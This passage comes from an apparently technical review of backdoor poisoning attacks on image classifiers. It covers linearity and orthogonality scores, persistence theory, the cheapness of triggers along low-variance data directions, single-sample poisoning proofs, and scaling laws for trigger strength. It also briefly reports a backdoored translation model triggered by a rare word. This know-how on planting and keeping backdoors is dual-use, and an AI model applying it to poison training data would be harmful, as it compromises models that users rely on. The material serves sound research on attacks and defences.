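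Their orthogonality score is the angle between the network's average gradient on clean samples and its average gradient on triggered samples. A gradient lists how sensitive the network's error is to each weight. At 90 degrees, a small gradient step that lowers the error on one set of samples has no first-order effect on the error on the other. Following earlier work, they count about 70 degrees as orthogonal.

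They report scores for 13 of the attacks on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. These are the values after 100 epochs:

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 100% | 0.99 | 79° |
| TrojanNN | patch | 100% | 1.00 | 75° |
| Dynamic | patch | 100% | 0.99 | 74° |
| Input-aware | patch that varies with the image | 99% | 0.99 | 71° |
| Blend | faint fixed pattern | 100% | 1.00 | 73° |
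| SIG | faint fence-like pattern | 100% | 0.77 | 72° |
| Reflection | faint reflection | 99% | 0.88 | 61° |
| Instagram | photo filter | 100% | 0.82 | 62° |
| DFST | photo filter | 100% | 0.79 | 64° |
| WaNet | slight warp | 99% | 0.82 | 65° |
| Invisible | faint noise that varies with the image | 100% | 1.00 | 70° |
| Lira | faint noise that varies with the image | 100% | 1.00 | 73° |
| Composite | combination of ordinary image features | 94% | 0.68 | 43° |
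| Clean network | none | – | 0.47 | 42° |

Every backdoored network scores higher on linearity than the clean one, which supports Wang and colleagues. But the attacks that succeed at least 99% of the time have linearity scores from 0.77 to 1.00, so near-perfect linearity isn't necessary for success.

The score also measures something narrower than a flat decision region. When a unit's summed input is large and positive, a little noise won't push it across the bend in the ReLU, so its response will look linear. Since Zhang and colleagues select the units that contribute most on triggered images, a high score may mostly reflect how strongly those units fire. Units that detect the trigger would score high whether or not linearity helped create the backdoor.

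### Changing the scores on purpose

Zhang and colleagues then varied six features of the attack, using a patch, a blended pattern and a warp as triggers. The table gives the lowest attack success rate and the range of both scores across all triggers and settings.

| What they varied | Lowest attack success rate | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction: 1%, 10% or 50% of the training data | 94.8% | 0.93–0.99 | 60–80° |
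| Confidence of the target label in training: 1.0, 0.6 or 0.2 | 98.9% | 0.91–0.99 | 63–79° |
| Trigger works only on images of one class | 89.2% | 0.82–0.99 | 47–53° |
| Extra images with random false triggers and correct labels | 99.6% | 0.82–0.99 | 60–72° |
| Penalty for activations unlike those of a clean network | 99.8% | 0.83–0.89 | 56–74° |
| Penalty for weights unlike those of a clean network | 94.5% | 0.66–0.97 | 54–77° |

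The penalty on weights is the most direct test of whether a backdoor depends on high linearity. At its strongest, it lowered the blended trigger's linearity to 0.66, but the attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time. This is good evidence that a working backdoor doesn't have to be almost perfectly linear. Linearity may still matter, since 0.66 is well above the clean network's 0.47, and none of these experiments brought a working backdoor down to that level. An attacker also has to control training to apply such a penalty. Ordinary poisoning may still tend to produce more linear backdoors, because nothing in training discourages them.

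Orthogonality is not required either. When the trigger worked only on images of one class, the angle dropped to around 50 degrees, but the attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time. The smaller angle makes sense because the network has to recognise the original class as well as the trigger, so the backdoor shares units with the normal task.

The scores are more useful for predicting which defences will fail. Fine-pruning, which removes suspicious units, cut the plain patch attack's success rate to 1.51% on CIFAR-10. When the patch worked only on images of class 3 and sent them to class 6, the success rate after fine-pruning was still 50.12%. The Reflection attack, which had middling scores, evaded all three methods for detecting a backdoored network and all four methods for finding poisoned images. It still worked 27% of the time after the most successful attempt at removal.

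Even here the pattern has exceptions. Lira scores 1.00 on linearity and 73 degrees on orthogonality, so it should be easy to remove according to Zhang and colleagues' account. But fine-pruning left it with a 60.37% success rate, and a method that retrains the network to imitate a cleaned copy left it at 100%. Zhang and colleagues also describe the Composite attack as resilient against all the defences, but one method found 80% of its poisoned images. Linearity and orthogonality seem to make a backdoor easier to isolate on average, but they don't determine whether a defence will work against a particular attack.

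### The lazy-regime theory behind these scores

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of why backdoors persist. They treat training as two tasks in sequence, first the trigger and then the normal task, because the networks learned the trigger within about 10 epochs and the normal task more slowly. They then analyze what happens to the backdoor while the network learns the normal task.

To get an answer they assume the lazy regime, in which a network's internal features barely move and training in effect fits only a linear read-out. Write θ_b for the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c for the weights after the clean stage. For a triggered input x, the approximation is

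f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b).

Here ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the change in the weights is perpendicular to ∇f, the last term is zero and the output on the triggered input stays the same. This result is their first persistence theorem, and it follows directly from the assumption.

Their second theorem allows some overlap. It shows that the backdoor's error after the clean stage is at most twice its earlier error plus twice the average squared change in the network's output on triggered inputs. That change is at most a constant times the overlap between the gradients of clean and triggered inputs. Clean training can therefore do less damage to the backdoor when the two kinds of input depend less on the same weights.

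The printed derivation contains an error. It assumes a network with more weights than training samples, but then inverts a matrix that has an inverse only if there are at least as many samples as weights. The usual fix, taking the smallest change in the weights that fits the clean data, leads to the same bound.

The lazy-regime assumption is harder to defend. During the clean stage, accuracy on normal images in the patch experiment rose from 71% to 94%. For the theory to apply, the network must have learned that much while its internal features stayed almost fixed. Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it did, although they do show that backdoors persist in practice.

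The angle they measure also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem uses the angle between the gradient of the network's output and the total change in the weights over the whole clean stage, while the score compares two average error gradients at a single moment. At 70 degrees, two directions still overlap by about a third (the cosine is 0.34). For error gradients, this overlap doesn't threaten the backdoor, because at any angle below 90 degrees, a small gradient step that lowers the clean error also slightly lowers the backdoor's error.

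More importantly for the flat-region account, the theory starts from a network that already has a backdoor. It can help explain why clean data don't remove the backdoor, but not why a few poisoned samples were enough to create it. The separate claim that a linear backdoor region forms and then persists doesn't explain this either, because Zhang and colleagues' proof cites their own measurements of linearity where it needs to derive that training produces such a region.

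### Smoothness around triggered inputs

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, studied the decision region without looking at individual units. They added random noise to images and measured how often the predicted label changed. If triggered images sit in a large region with a single label, noise should rarely change that label.

They took 250 noisy copies of each test image and computed the entropy of the resulting labels,

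W(x) = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of copies that get label k. W is zero if all the copies get the same label. If half get one label and half another, it is about 0.69. A low W therefore means a stable label, which the researchers call a smooth decision surface.

Grosse and colleagues found that labels were much more stable around triggered images than around clean ones, both in small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because a stamped picture of a dog still looks mostly like a dog, so one might expect a little noise to return it to its original class. The extra stability was absent when they stamped images with a pattern that the network had not seen in training.

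The more successful a backdoor was, the less the network's answer tended to depend on the rest of the image. Across CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors of varying quality, the correlation between average W and the attack success rate was −0.77. For a Fashion-MNIST attack that gave each class its own target label, it was −0.58.

These results support the weaker geometric claim from the three-input example, that the trigger's slice lies inside a thick slab with one label. The noise moves an image both along the slice and slightly off it, producing inputs that no longer look like ordinary photographs. This partly addresses the concern that attack success rates are measured only on stamped photographs. But the noisy copies all surround real test images, so most of the slice remains untested. W also depends only on which label scores highest, so it cannot show whether the network's internal response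 is linear. In the three-input example, all the networks would look stable well inside the region labelled B, whether the added term was straight or curved.

Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 comparison is that Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, at about 60% clean accuracy, because they worried that overfitting might affect the measurements. A network that gets four in ten clean images wrong is probably unsure about many of the others, so noise easily changes its predictions for them. The gap between clean and triggered images might therefore be smaller in a well-trained network. The Fashion-MNIST networks reached about 90% clean accuracy and showed the same effect, so undertraining probably doesn't explain all of it.

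Smoothness also occurs with patterns that were not planted as backdoors. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, the detection method that searches for small patches, to generate patterns for both clean and backdoored networks. Every pattern caused all the images they tried to be classified as its target label and made the labels unusually stable, although none of these patterns had appeared in training. Stability seems to accompany any pattern strong enough to override the rest of the image. It is therefore evidence of what a working trigger does, but much weaker evidence of how the network came to respond to it.

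### Triggers that are not patches

Grosse and colleagues used patches as triggers, so the flat slice had a clear meaning in their experiments. It has no clear meaning when the trigger is a warp, a photo filter or a faint pattern that varies with the image, because two triggered images might have no pixel values in common.

In an extreme case, the trigger shifts a picture one pixel to the right, and the column that falls off the edge reappears on the left. Every possible image is the shifted version of some image, so the set of triggered images is the whole input space. A complete backdoor in the theorem's sense would therefore have to give every input the target label. A warp that loses no information has the same problem. Such a trigger can work only by exploiting what natural photographs look like. The network can learn that unwarped photographs rarely have certain small distortions, but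 the definition of a slice doesn't account for this property of photographs.

These attacks still work about as well as patches. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 96.71% for a warp and 99.34% for a filter. A flat region in pixel space can therefore explain at most why patch attacks work, not why networks are easy to backdoor in general.

NONE lowered the rates to 0.69% for the warp and 1.20% for the filter. As with patches, the result fits two explanations. Wang and colleagues could argue that linearity matters inside the network even when the trigger isn't flat in pixel space. But NONE also removes poisoned images, which can stand out in a network's activations whatever kind of trigger they carry, so their removal may explain the drop.

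The usual reply, from Wang and colleagues' paper on reverse-engineering triggers, is that the flat region reappears in feature space as fixed values in a few units of an internal layer. Parts of Zhang and colleagues' data support this. Attacks that compute a different pattern for every image have no single slice in pixel space, but their linearity scores are 0.99 or 1.00, as high as those of fixed patches, so the units that respond to these triggers do so very regularly. Warps and filters fit less well, with scores of about 0.8, and the Composite attack scores only 0.68. Anyone who holds that flatness in feature space is the general rule would have to explain why these backdoors work almost as reliably with so much less of it. The comparison is indirect, however, because the linearity score measures how units react to noise, while Wang and colleagues require the units to take fixed values.

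Finding such a region with their method isn't independent evidence for it, because the search rewards flatness and so will tend to return something flat. For each possible target label, the method searches for a change to the input and a mask over the features at the same time. It favours solutions in which triggered images have nearly equal activations in the masked units, and it limits how many units the mask may cover.

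The choice of layer matters too. Near the output, flatness is almost automatic, because a network that is nearly certain of its answer gives nearly the same output for every image with that label. This holds for clear photographs of cats as well as for triggered images. A fair test would run the same search on ordinary classes, at the same layer and with the same limit on the mask. If cat photographs lie as close to a flat region as triggered images do, the flatness comes from confident classification and has no special connection to backdoors.

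## Why even linear classifiers can be backdoored

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total. It has no hidden layers and no units that switch on or off, but an additive trigger still works on it. Write θ for the list of weights, v for the trigger's direction (a list of length 1) and α for its strength. Then

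θ·(x + αv) = θ·x + α(θ·v).

The trigger changes every input's score by the same amount, α(θ·v), so one trigger can work on inputs that have nothing in common. The attack succeeds if θ·v is large enough for this shift to outweigh the normal scores.

A weight along v also affects clean inputs, but the effect depends on how much clean data vary in that direction. Suppose θ·v = 4. A trigger of strength 0.5 then shifts every score by 2. If clean inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along v, the same weight changes a typical clean score by about 0.04. The clean training data therefore do almost nothing to rule out such a weight. (For the same reason, a plain linear term could carry the backdoor in the three-input example when clean x3 was always zero.)

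For linear models, we can determine exactly whether training on a small share of poisoned samples produces such a weight.

### A solvable model of poisoned training

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse the following set-up:

- Clean inputs come from two equally common classes. Each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and the two clouds have the same shape but different centres, μ and −μ.
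- The attacker takes a share π of the whole training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each sample and changes its label to +1.
- Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the weights small.
- The number of dimensions p grows in proportion to the number of samples n, with κ = p/n. Classical statistics usually assumes that n is far larger than p, which is a poor description of image data.

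Two quantities determine the outcome. The benign alignment θ·μ is the average score of clean inputs from class +1, and the trigger alignment is θ·v. If the attacker uses strength α_test at test time, the attack success rate is

Φ((α_test(θ·v) − θ·μ) / σ),

where σ is the spread of the scores and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

For the squared loss, and a trigger direction roughly unrelated to the difference between the classes, the trigger alignment is

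θ·v = Aα / (B + Cα²),

with

- A = τπg(1 + 2τ(1 − π)m)
- B = 1 + τm
- C = τπg(1 + τ(1 − π)m).

Here m measures how well the clean classes separate, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the trigger. The trigger's direction enters only through g. If v is one of the main axes of the clean data and s is the standard deviation along it, then g = 1/(λ + τs²). A larger g always gives a larger trigger alignment, so the best direction for the attacker is the axis along which clean data vary least.

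Most patches don't lie along a main axis. For these patches, if the penalty is small, g depends on how much of the variation along v can't be predicted from the rest of the image. This follows from a standard identity for inverse covariance matrices. A corner pixel's brightness varies a lot from photo to photo, but its neighbours usually predict it well. A patch that doesn't match its surroundings can therefore act as a low-variance trigger even though the pixels it covers vary.

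To get a sense of scale, we can apply the formulas to a case with a 5% poison fraction, no penalty, far more samples than dimensions, and class centres one standard deviation from the midpoint between them. The trigger has strength 0.5 in both training and testing.

| Clean standard deviation along the trigger | Trigger alignment | Triggered inputs labelled +1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
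| 1 | 0.04 | 17% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 76% | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.95 | 98% | 84.1% |

An unpoisoned classifier is 84.1% accurate here and already labels 16% of class −1 as +1, so the attack in the top row has failed. In the bottom row, the same trigger nearly always works, and the loss of clean accuracy is too small to see.

### Why stronger training triggers can weaken an attack

The weight along v, θ·v, rises with α, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls. When α is close to zero, the poisoned samples look like ordinary members of class −1 with the wrong label, and a weight along v does little to fit them. When α is very large, a tiny weight is enough to fit them. The squared loss is lowest when each sample scores 1 in favour of its label, and the average poisoned score approaches 1 as α grows, so the weight has to shrink in proportion to 1/α.

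With the logistic loss, which is more common for classification, samples already well inside the correct region hardly affect the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment again peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero at least as fast as log α/α, up to a constant.

The decline matters to an attacker whose test trigger has a fixed strength, such as a sticker that has to stay small. In the middle row of the table, raising the training strength from 0.5 to 2 while the test strength stays at 0.5 cuts the success rate from 76% to 39%. If the test strength rises to match, the formulas show that the average score of triggered inputs instead climbs steadily towards 1.

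Clean accuracy behaves even more oddly, because it tends to rise as the training trigger gets stronger. It equals Φ(θ·μ/σ), and when μ and v are main axes of the data,

σ² = (s_μ²/‖μ‖²)(θ·μ)² + s²(θ·v)² + ζ,

where s_μ is the standard deviation along μ. The last term, ζ, is noise that the weights pick up from a limited number of training samples, and it scales with κ.

When the trigger is very weak, the poisoned samples act as ordinary labelling errors and reduce θ·μ. A stronger trigger lets the classifier fit them through v, so θ·μ recovers. This recovery helps when ζ is present, because a larger θ·μ then stands out more clearly from the noise. Without ζ, and with a negligible trigger term, it would not help, because the signal and the spread would grow together. Using the means and covariances of two CIFAR-10 classes, Flynn and colleagues calculate that ζ makes up 19.67% of σ², while the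 terms involving the trigger make up less than 0.5%.

The rise in accuracy is less firmly established than the rise in θ·μ. Flynn and colleagues prove that θ·μ rises for the squared loss, but they drop the trigger term when they derive accuracy from alignment. That term causes the dip to 82.8% in the table, so accuracy doesn't have to rise at every step. For other losses, their proofs mostly compare the two ends of the curve and don't establish how it behaves between them.

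### Checks on CIFAR-10

Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, training on about 9,600 of them. They poisoned 5% with a 2 × 2 patch in the top left corner, varied the patch's strength in training from 0 to 1.5, and fixed it at 0.5 in testing. At 0.5, the patch brightens each of its four pixels by about 14% of the full range. They repeated each experiment 25 times with different random splits.

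Logistic regression on the raw pixels closely followed the theoretical curves. As training strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave nearly the same results, which suggests that finer details of the images have little effect on this classifier.

ResNet-18 showed the same patterns. To test the effect of direction, Flynn and colleagues also used 20 of the data's principal axes as triggers, all at strength 0.5. The attack worked best along low-variance axes. This agreement with the theory is only qualitative, because the theory gives no formula for a ResNet. Still, since the triggers differed in direction but not in strength, the experiment is the best evidence here that the low-variance explanation applies beyond linear models.

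### Overlap between clean and triggered data

A more general argument doesn't depend on the type of classifier. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) treats training on the poisoned set as an ordinary learning problem with two kinds of data, clean and poisoned. Each sample has probability π of receiving the trigger and the target label. The trigger is the same in training and testing.

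Let E be the average error that the trained model makes on fresh data from this mixture. Let T be the probability that a clean input lies far from its class centre along the trigger's direction, where "far" means at least a quarter of the trigger's length. (Take the larger of the two classes' values.) If error is the absolute gap between predicted and true probabilities, their upper bounds become

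clean error ≤ (E + T)/(1 − π)

backdoor error ≤ (E + T)/π.

A good learning method makes E small given enough data. T measures how much clean and triggered inputs can overlap, and more data can't reduce it. Where they don't overlap, the model can learn the backdoor like any other pattern.

The bounds assume that the clean density falls steadily away from each class centre, and that the trigger is long enough relative to its component along the direction from one class to the other. Under these conditions, a trigger of a given length gives the best bounds when it points in the direction where the density falls fastest. For Gaussian data, that is again the axis with the smallest variance. The true errors could behave slightly differently from the bounds.

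Wang and colleagues also work out how strong the trigger must be for an attack to succeed, meaning that its errors on both clean and triggered data shrink as fast as a clean model's error. With Gaussian data and a fixed π, the squared length of the trigger has to grow in proportion to ln n. The requirement rises because the clean model keeps improving with more data, not because the backdoor gets harder to learn in absolute terms. Going from 10,000 samples to a million requires a trigger only about 22% longer.

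If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, T is zero for any trigger in that direction, however short. The black corner of an MNIST image is an example. Wang and colleagues used a 2 × 2 corner patch of brightness 5 out of 255, which is almost invisible, and got a 98% attack success rate at a 5% poison fraction, 92% at 1% and 41% at 0.1%.

Their other experiments are weaker tests. In a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian data, the backdoor error was lowest when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. But this axis was also perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so the experiment doesn't show which property lowered the error. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy rose from 51% to 99% as they raised the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30. However, the patch overwrites the original pixels, so a value of 1 changes a bright corner more than a value of 30 does. Pixel value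 therefore isn't a sound measure of trigger strength on photographs, though it is on MNIST's black corners.

They also report that three stealthy attacks change low-variance dimensions more than high-variance ones. But they measure each change in units of that dimension's standard deviation, so even an equal change in every dimension would look larger where the variance is low.

Wang and colleagues extend the zero-variance result to generative models. In text, a rare word can serve as an unused direction. When they inserted "Brunson" into sentences given to a translation model, the attacker's chosen word appeared in over 96% of the outputs, and a standard score of translation quality fell by only 0.3%.

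### One poisoned sample

The bound on backdoor error has π in the denominator, so with one poisoned sample among n, it is n(E + T), which is usually too large to guarantee anything. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed when π shrinks towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues show that it can, if the poisoned sample is long enough.

Their theorem for linear classifiers assumes that training finds the θ that minimises

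½‖θ‖² + c·Σ max(0, 1 − yθ·x),

where the sum runs over the training samples and y is the label, +1 or −1. A sample adds nothing to the sum once its score favours the correct label by at least 1. Every clean input has length at most R, and every clean score lies between −B and B. The attacker has to know R, B, n, c, the type of model and the training algorithm, but doesn't need to see any of the training data.

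The attack has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Add one training sample, ru, with the label +1.
3. At test time, add the trigger B·r·u to any input.

The length r has to satisfy

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/c)).

In this formula, τ is an upper bound on the absolute value of the cosine between u and each training input (it is unrelated to Flynn and colleagues' τ). In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the bound holds with high probability even when τ is small.

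The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has finished but the poisoned sample's score is below 1. Moving θ slightly towards the poisoned sample can raise the loss from the penalty and the clean samples at a rate of at most 1 + cnτRr, while it lowers the poisoned sample's loss at a rate of cr². If r satisfies the condition, the reduction is larger, so the loss was not at its minimum. The poisoned sample must therefore score at least 1. At test time, the trigger adds at least B to a score that was no lower than −B, so the new score is at least zero and the classifier outputs +1.

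To guarantee that the cosine condition holds with 99% probability on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the formula requires a poisoned sample more than 4,500 times as long as the longest clean image vector. The requirement is this large partly because the proof allows for every clean sample counteracting the backdoor at once.

Flynn and colleagues' formulas suggest a milder trade-off. When π and the penalty are small and the test strength matches the training strength, the average score of triggered inputs depends on the attack almost entirely through πα²/s². A hundredfold cut in poisoned samples then requires a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. Extrapolating to a single poisoned sample would give a strength of roughly √n standard deviations, but their theory doesn't cover this case because it keeps π fixed as n grows.

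If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data are always zero, the attack is guaranteed to succeed as long as r exceeds 1/√c. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned classifier then gives exactly the same scores on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one, because the penalty and the loss each split into a clean part and a trigger part, which training minimises separately.

This result also qualifies the claim that an arbitrarily short trigger can work. If the only poisoned sample is shorter than 1/√c, the penalty on large weights keeps the sample's score below 1 even when the sample lies in an empty direction, so the attacker has to amplify the trigger further at test time. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model learns the poisoned data as fast as it would learn clean data.

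### The extension to ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the theorem to ReLU networks with any number of layers, but under much stronger assumptions. The networks must have no bias terms and very wide layers, and training must move the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. This is close to the lazy regime, where they say their results are most relevant. The attacker must also know how quickly the trained network's output can change near the poisoned sample.

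The proof tracks the poisoned sample through the layers and shows that its score becomes clearly positive once the sample vector is long enough. Depth makes the poisoned sample less distinct from clean data, so the guarantee requires a longer vector in a deeper network. According to the paper's formula for wide random layers, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two.

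To activate the backdoor, the attacker relies on the fact that doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. If x_p is the poisoned sample,

f(x + αx_p) = α·f(x_p + x/α).

When α is large, the clean image x is a tiny disturbance to x_p, and the output stays positive. But the same equation holds for a clean network. Any direction with a positive score can serve as a trigger for +1 if the attacker scales it up enough. The poisoned sample lets the attacker choose the direction before training, so they don't have to search the trained network for one.

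In experiments on seven data sets, with results averaged over ten random splits, a single poisoned sample was enough to plant a backdoor. On the classification tasks, one of which used a six-layer network to separate CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles, the models assigned the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger. Performance on clean inputs was unchanged or slightly worse. The poisoned samples were far shorter than the theorem requires, and the one for CIFAR-10 was no longer than the longest clean image.

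The CIFAR-10 trigger, however, was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which makes it very different from a small sticker on a stop sign. Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a defender could spot the attack, but a simple check for unusually long inputs would catch many of these triggers.

### Implications for explanations based on nonlinearity or depth

Linear classifiers can be backdoored even though they have no bends or hidden layers, so neither is necessary for backdoors in general. Linearity isn't enough to make an attack easy, either. The three classifiers in the table above are all linear, but whether a trigger of the same strength succeeds depends on the variance of the clean data. This weakens the claim that linear units are the root cause, though a linear response does give a trigger the same effect on every input.

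The low-variance account still has limits as an explanation of deep networks. It assumes a fixed set of features in which to measure variance. For a linear model, these are the pixels. Wang and colleagues' argument also allows them to be the outputs of a network's feature layers, but training can change those outputs in response to the trigger. Flynn and colleagues' formulas also require a convex loss, which has a single lowest point that training will reach. A deep network's loss has many low points, and which one training reaches can depend on the starting weights and the order of the samples. Both papers prove their sharpest results for two classes of Gaussian data, but photographs of ten kinds of object form ten classes and are not Gaussian.

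Linear classifiers can't implement some known backdoors, such as Gu and colleagues' next-digit attack on MNIST. Suppose a linear classifier gives each digit a score and chooses the highest. A trigger in a corner that is otherwise always black adds a fixed amount to each digit's score. To turn 0s into 1s, it has to add more to the score for 1 than to the score for 0. The same applies to each later pair, so the amount added has to increase with every digit from 0 to 9. But turning 9s into 0s requires the trigger to add more for 0 than for 9, which contradicts this. The attack therefore has to combine the trigger with features of the digit, which requires a nonlinear model. Seddik and Seddik's single quadratic neuron is about the simplest such model.

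## How feature learning lowers the cost of a trigger

A neural network can learn new features during training, whereas a linear classifier can only reweight the features it starts with. If the training data contain a trigger, one of the network's new features can be a trigger detector. To calculate how much this helps an attacker, Seddik and Seddik add a single squared term to a linear classifier. In their formulas, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the training data needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the one with the squared term.

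### The quadratic neuron

The training data form three bell-shaped clusters with the same spread:

- clean samples of the source class, centred on μ, with the label +1
- clean samples of the target class, centred on −μ, with the label −1
- poisoned samples, centred on μ + αv, with the label −1. These come from the source class, and the attacker has shifted them by α in the direction v.

The source and target classes start out equally large, and π is the poisoned share of the source class alone. The model gives each input the score

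f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and answers with the sign of the score. The neuron measures how far the input lies along a feature direction u and squares the result. The curvature β sets how much this squared feature counts, and with β = 0 the model is a linear classifier.

In the lazy regime, u stays at its random starting value. For inputs with 784 values, such as MNIST digits, a random direction typically has 1/28 of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. The trigger therefore barely changes the squared feature, so Seddik and Seddik treat the lazy model as linear. In the feature-learning regime, they set u to the direction with the greatest overlap and train w, β and c.

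To simplify the formulas, we rescale the input so that each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Then S is the length of μ, T is the length of v, and A = αT is how far the trigger moves an input. With S = 1.5, the best clean classifier is right 93.3% of the time. We also assume the trigger is at right angles to the difference between the classes, because a trigger that points partly towards the target class would fool even a clean classifier some of the time.

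### Where the two exponents come from

Both scaling laws follow from least squares. When a model gains a feature unrelated to its existing ones, the weight on that feature is the average product of the feature and the error it should correct, divided by the feature's variance.

A clean classifier gives the centre of the source class a score of S²/(1 + S²), or 0.69 for S = 1.5. The poisoned samples look like source samples but have the label −1, so their scores are too high by

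G = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²),

which is 1.69 here. They make up a share π/2 of the training data.

Write t for an input's position along the trigger after rescaling. Clean samples have an average t of zero and a variance of 1, and poisoned samples have an average of A. A linear model can therefore correct the error with a weight on t of about −(π/2)·A·G. At test time the trigger moves t by A, which changes the score by about

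−(π/2)·A²·G.

The feature-learning model can also use t²/2. The trigger raises the average of this feature by A²/2, and its variance on clean data is 1/2. The same calculation gives β ≈ −(π/2)·A²·G, and on a triggered input the squared term contributes about

−(π/4)·A⁴·G.

In both models, the trigger's strength affects the score twice, once when training sets the weight and once when the attacker uses the trigger. Each time, it contributes a factor of A in the linear model and A² in the feature-learning model, which squares the feature. To change the score by a fixed amount, the attacker must therefore keep πA² constant for the linear model and πA⁴ constant for the feature-learning model. This means α grows as π^(−1/2) in the first case but only as π^(−1/4) in the second.

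On clean data β is zero, so the poison itself switches the detector on. Its effect levels off as the trigger gets stronger, because the poisoned samples' errors shrink and training gains less from a larger weight. For rare poison and strong triggers, Seddik and Seddik get

attack success rate = Φ(−S + F·(1 + 2S²)/S),

where F = πA²/(πA² + 2) in the linear regime and F = πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) with feature learning. For S = 1.5, the rate rises from 6.7% at F = 0, the clean classifier's ordinary error rate, to a ceiling of 98.5% at F = 1. The ceiling is the same in both regimes, so feature learning makes a successful attack cheaper without making the best possible attack any better.

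Average clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², but accuracy on each class changes to first order. Seddik and Seddik conclude from the average that a defender has no first-order sign of the attack to look for. At π = 0.01 and S = 1.5, however, their derivation implies that accuracy on the source class falls by about 0.28 percentage points and accuracy on the target class rises by the same amount.

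### The cost of a 90% success rate

Suppose S = 1.5, T = 1 and the attacker wants a success rate of 90%. Then F has to equal

κ = S(S + 1.28)/(1 + 2S²) = 0.759,

where 1.28 is the point below which 90% of a standard bell curve lies. Solving for the strength gives

α = √(6.29/π) in the linear regime

α = (12.57/π)^(1/4) with feature learning.

At π = 0.01 the attacker needs a strength of about 25.1 against the linear model and 6.0 against the feature learner. At π = 0.0001 the strengths are about 251 and 18.8.

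These formulas are exact only in the limit of very small π. Seddik and Seddik also give exact expressions for any π, and solving those numerically shows that the small-π formulas overestimate how effective the attack is at ordinary poison fractions.

| Poison fraction (share of source class) | Linear regime | Feature learning, limit formula | Feature learning, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
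| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

With 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger of strength 6.0 succeeds about 80% of the time. This differs from the limit formula's prediction because triggered inputs vary randomly. For an input at A + z along the trigger, the squared feature is A² + 2Az + z², which magnifies the variation z. The limit formula leaves this out because 2Az becomes small next to A² when A is large.

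Feature learning therefore helps the attacker most in stealthy attacks that use very little poison. At a poison fraction of 10% it helps very little, because the linear model needs a trigger only 1.3 times as strong as a network that learns features does. The factor rises to 3.3 at 1% and 13 at 0.01%.

### Which trigger directions are cheap

Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger must be stronger along a direction in which the data vary a lot, although they write the opposite. They define T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the clean data within a class. If v is a principal axis of the data with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and so to s. A trigger that needs strength 6.0 along an axis with s = 1 needs strength 60 where s = 10 and 0.6 where s = 0.1.

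The best direction for an attacker is therefore the one in which clean data vary least, as Flynn and colleagues found for linear models. The mistake does not affect either exponent, but it changes the meaning of the experiments. Seddik and Seddik used the axis with the largest variance to represent a stealthy attacker, and by their own formula that is the worst axis the attacker could choose.

### Experiments on synthetic and image data

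They tested the theory on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image sets: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class means and covariance, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussians with those parameters, and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. As π varied from 1% to 36%, the fits showed the required strength scaling as about π^(−1/4) with feature learning and π^(−1/2) without it.

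The points in this test come from the same kind of clusters that the theory assumes. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra and suggests that 10,000 samples are enough for it to apply, but it doesn't show that the law holds for real photographs. A single exponent also describes the tested range poorly. For S = 1.5, the exact formula gives an average exponent of about −0.23 between π = 10% and 1% when the target is 60% success, but about −0.11 when the target is 90%.

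Seddik and Seddik also list success rates at fixed strengths. These are the results at π = 0.01, with the feature-learning model first in each pair:

| Data | Success at α = 1 | Success at α = 5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% | 93% / 93% |
| MNIST | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% | 97% / 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% | 97% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% | 71% / 66% |

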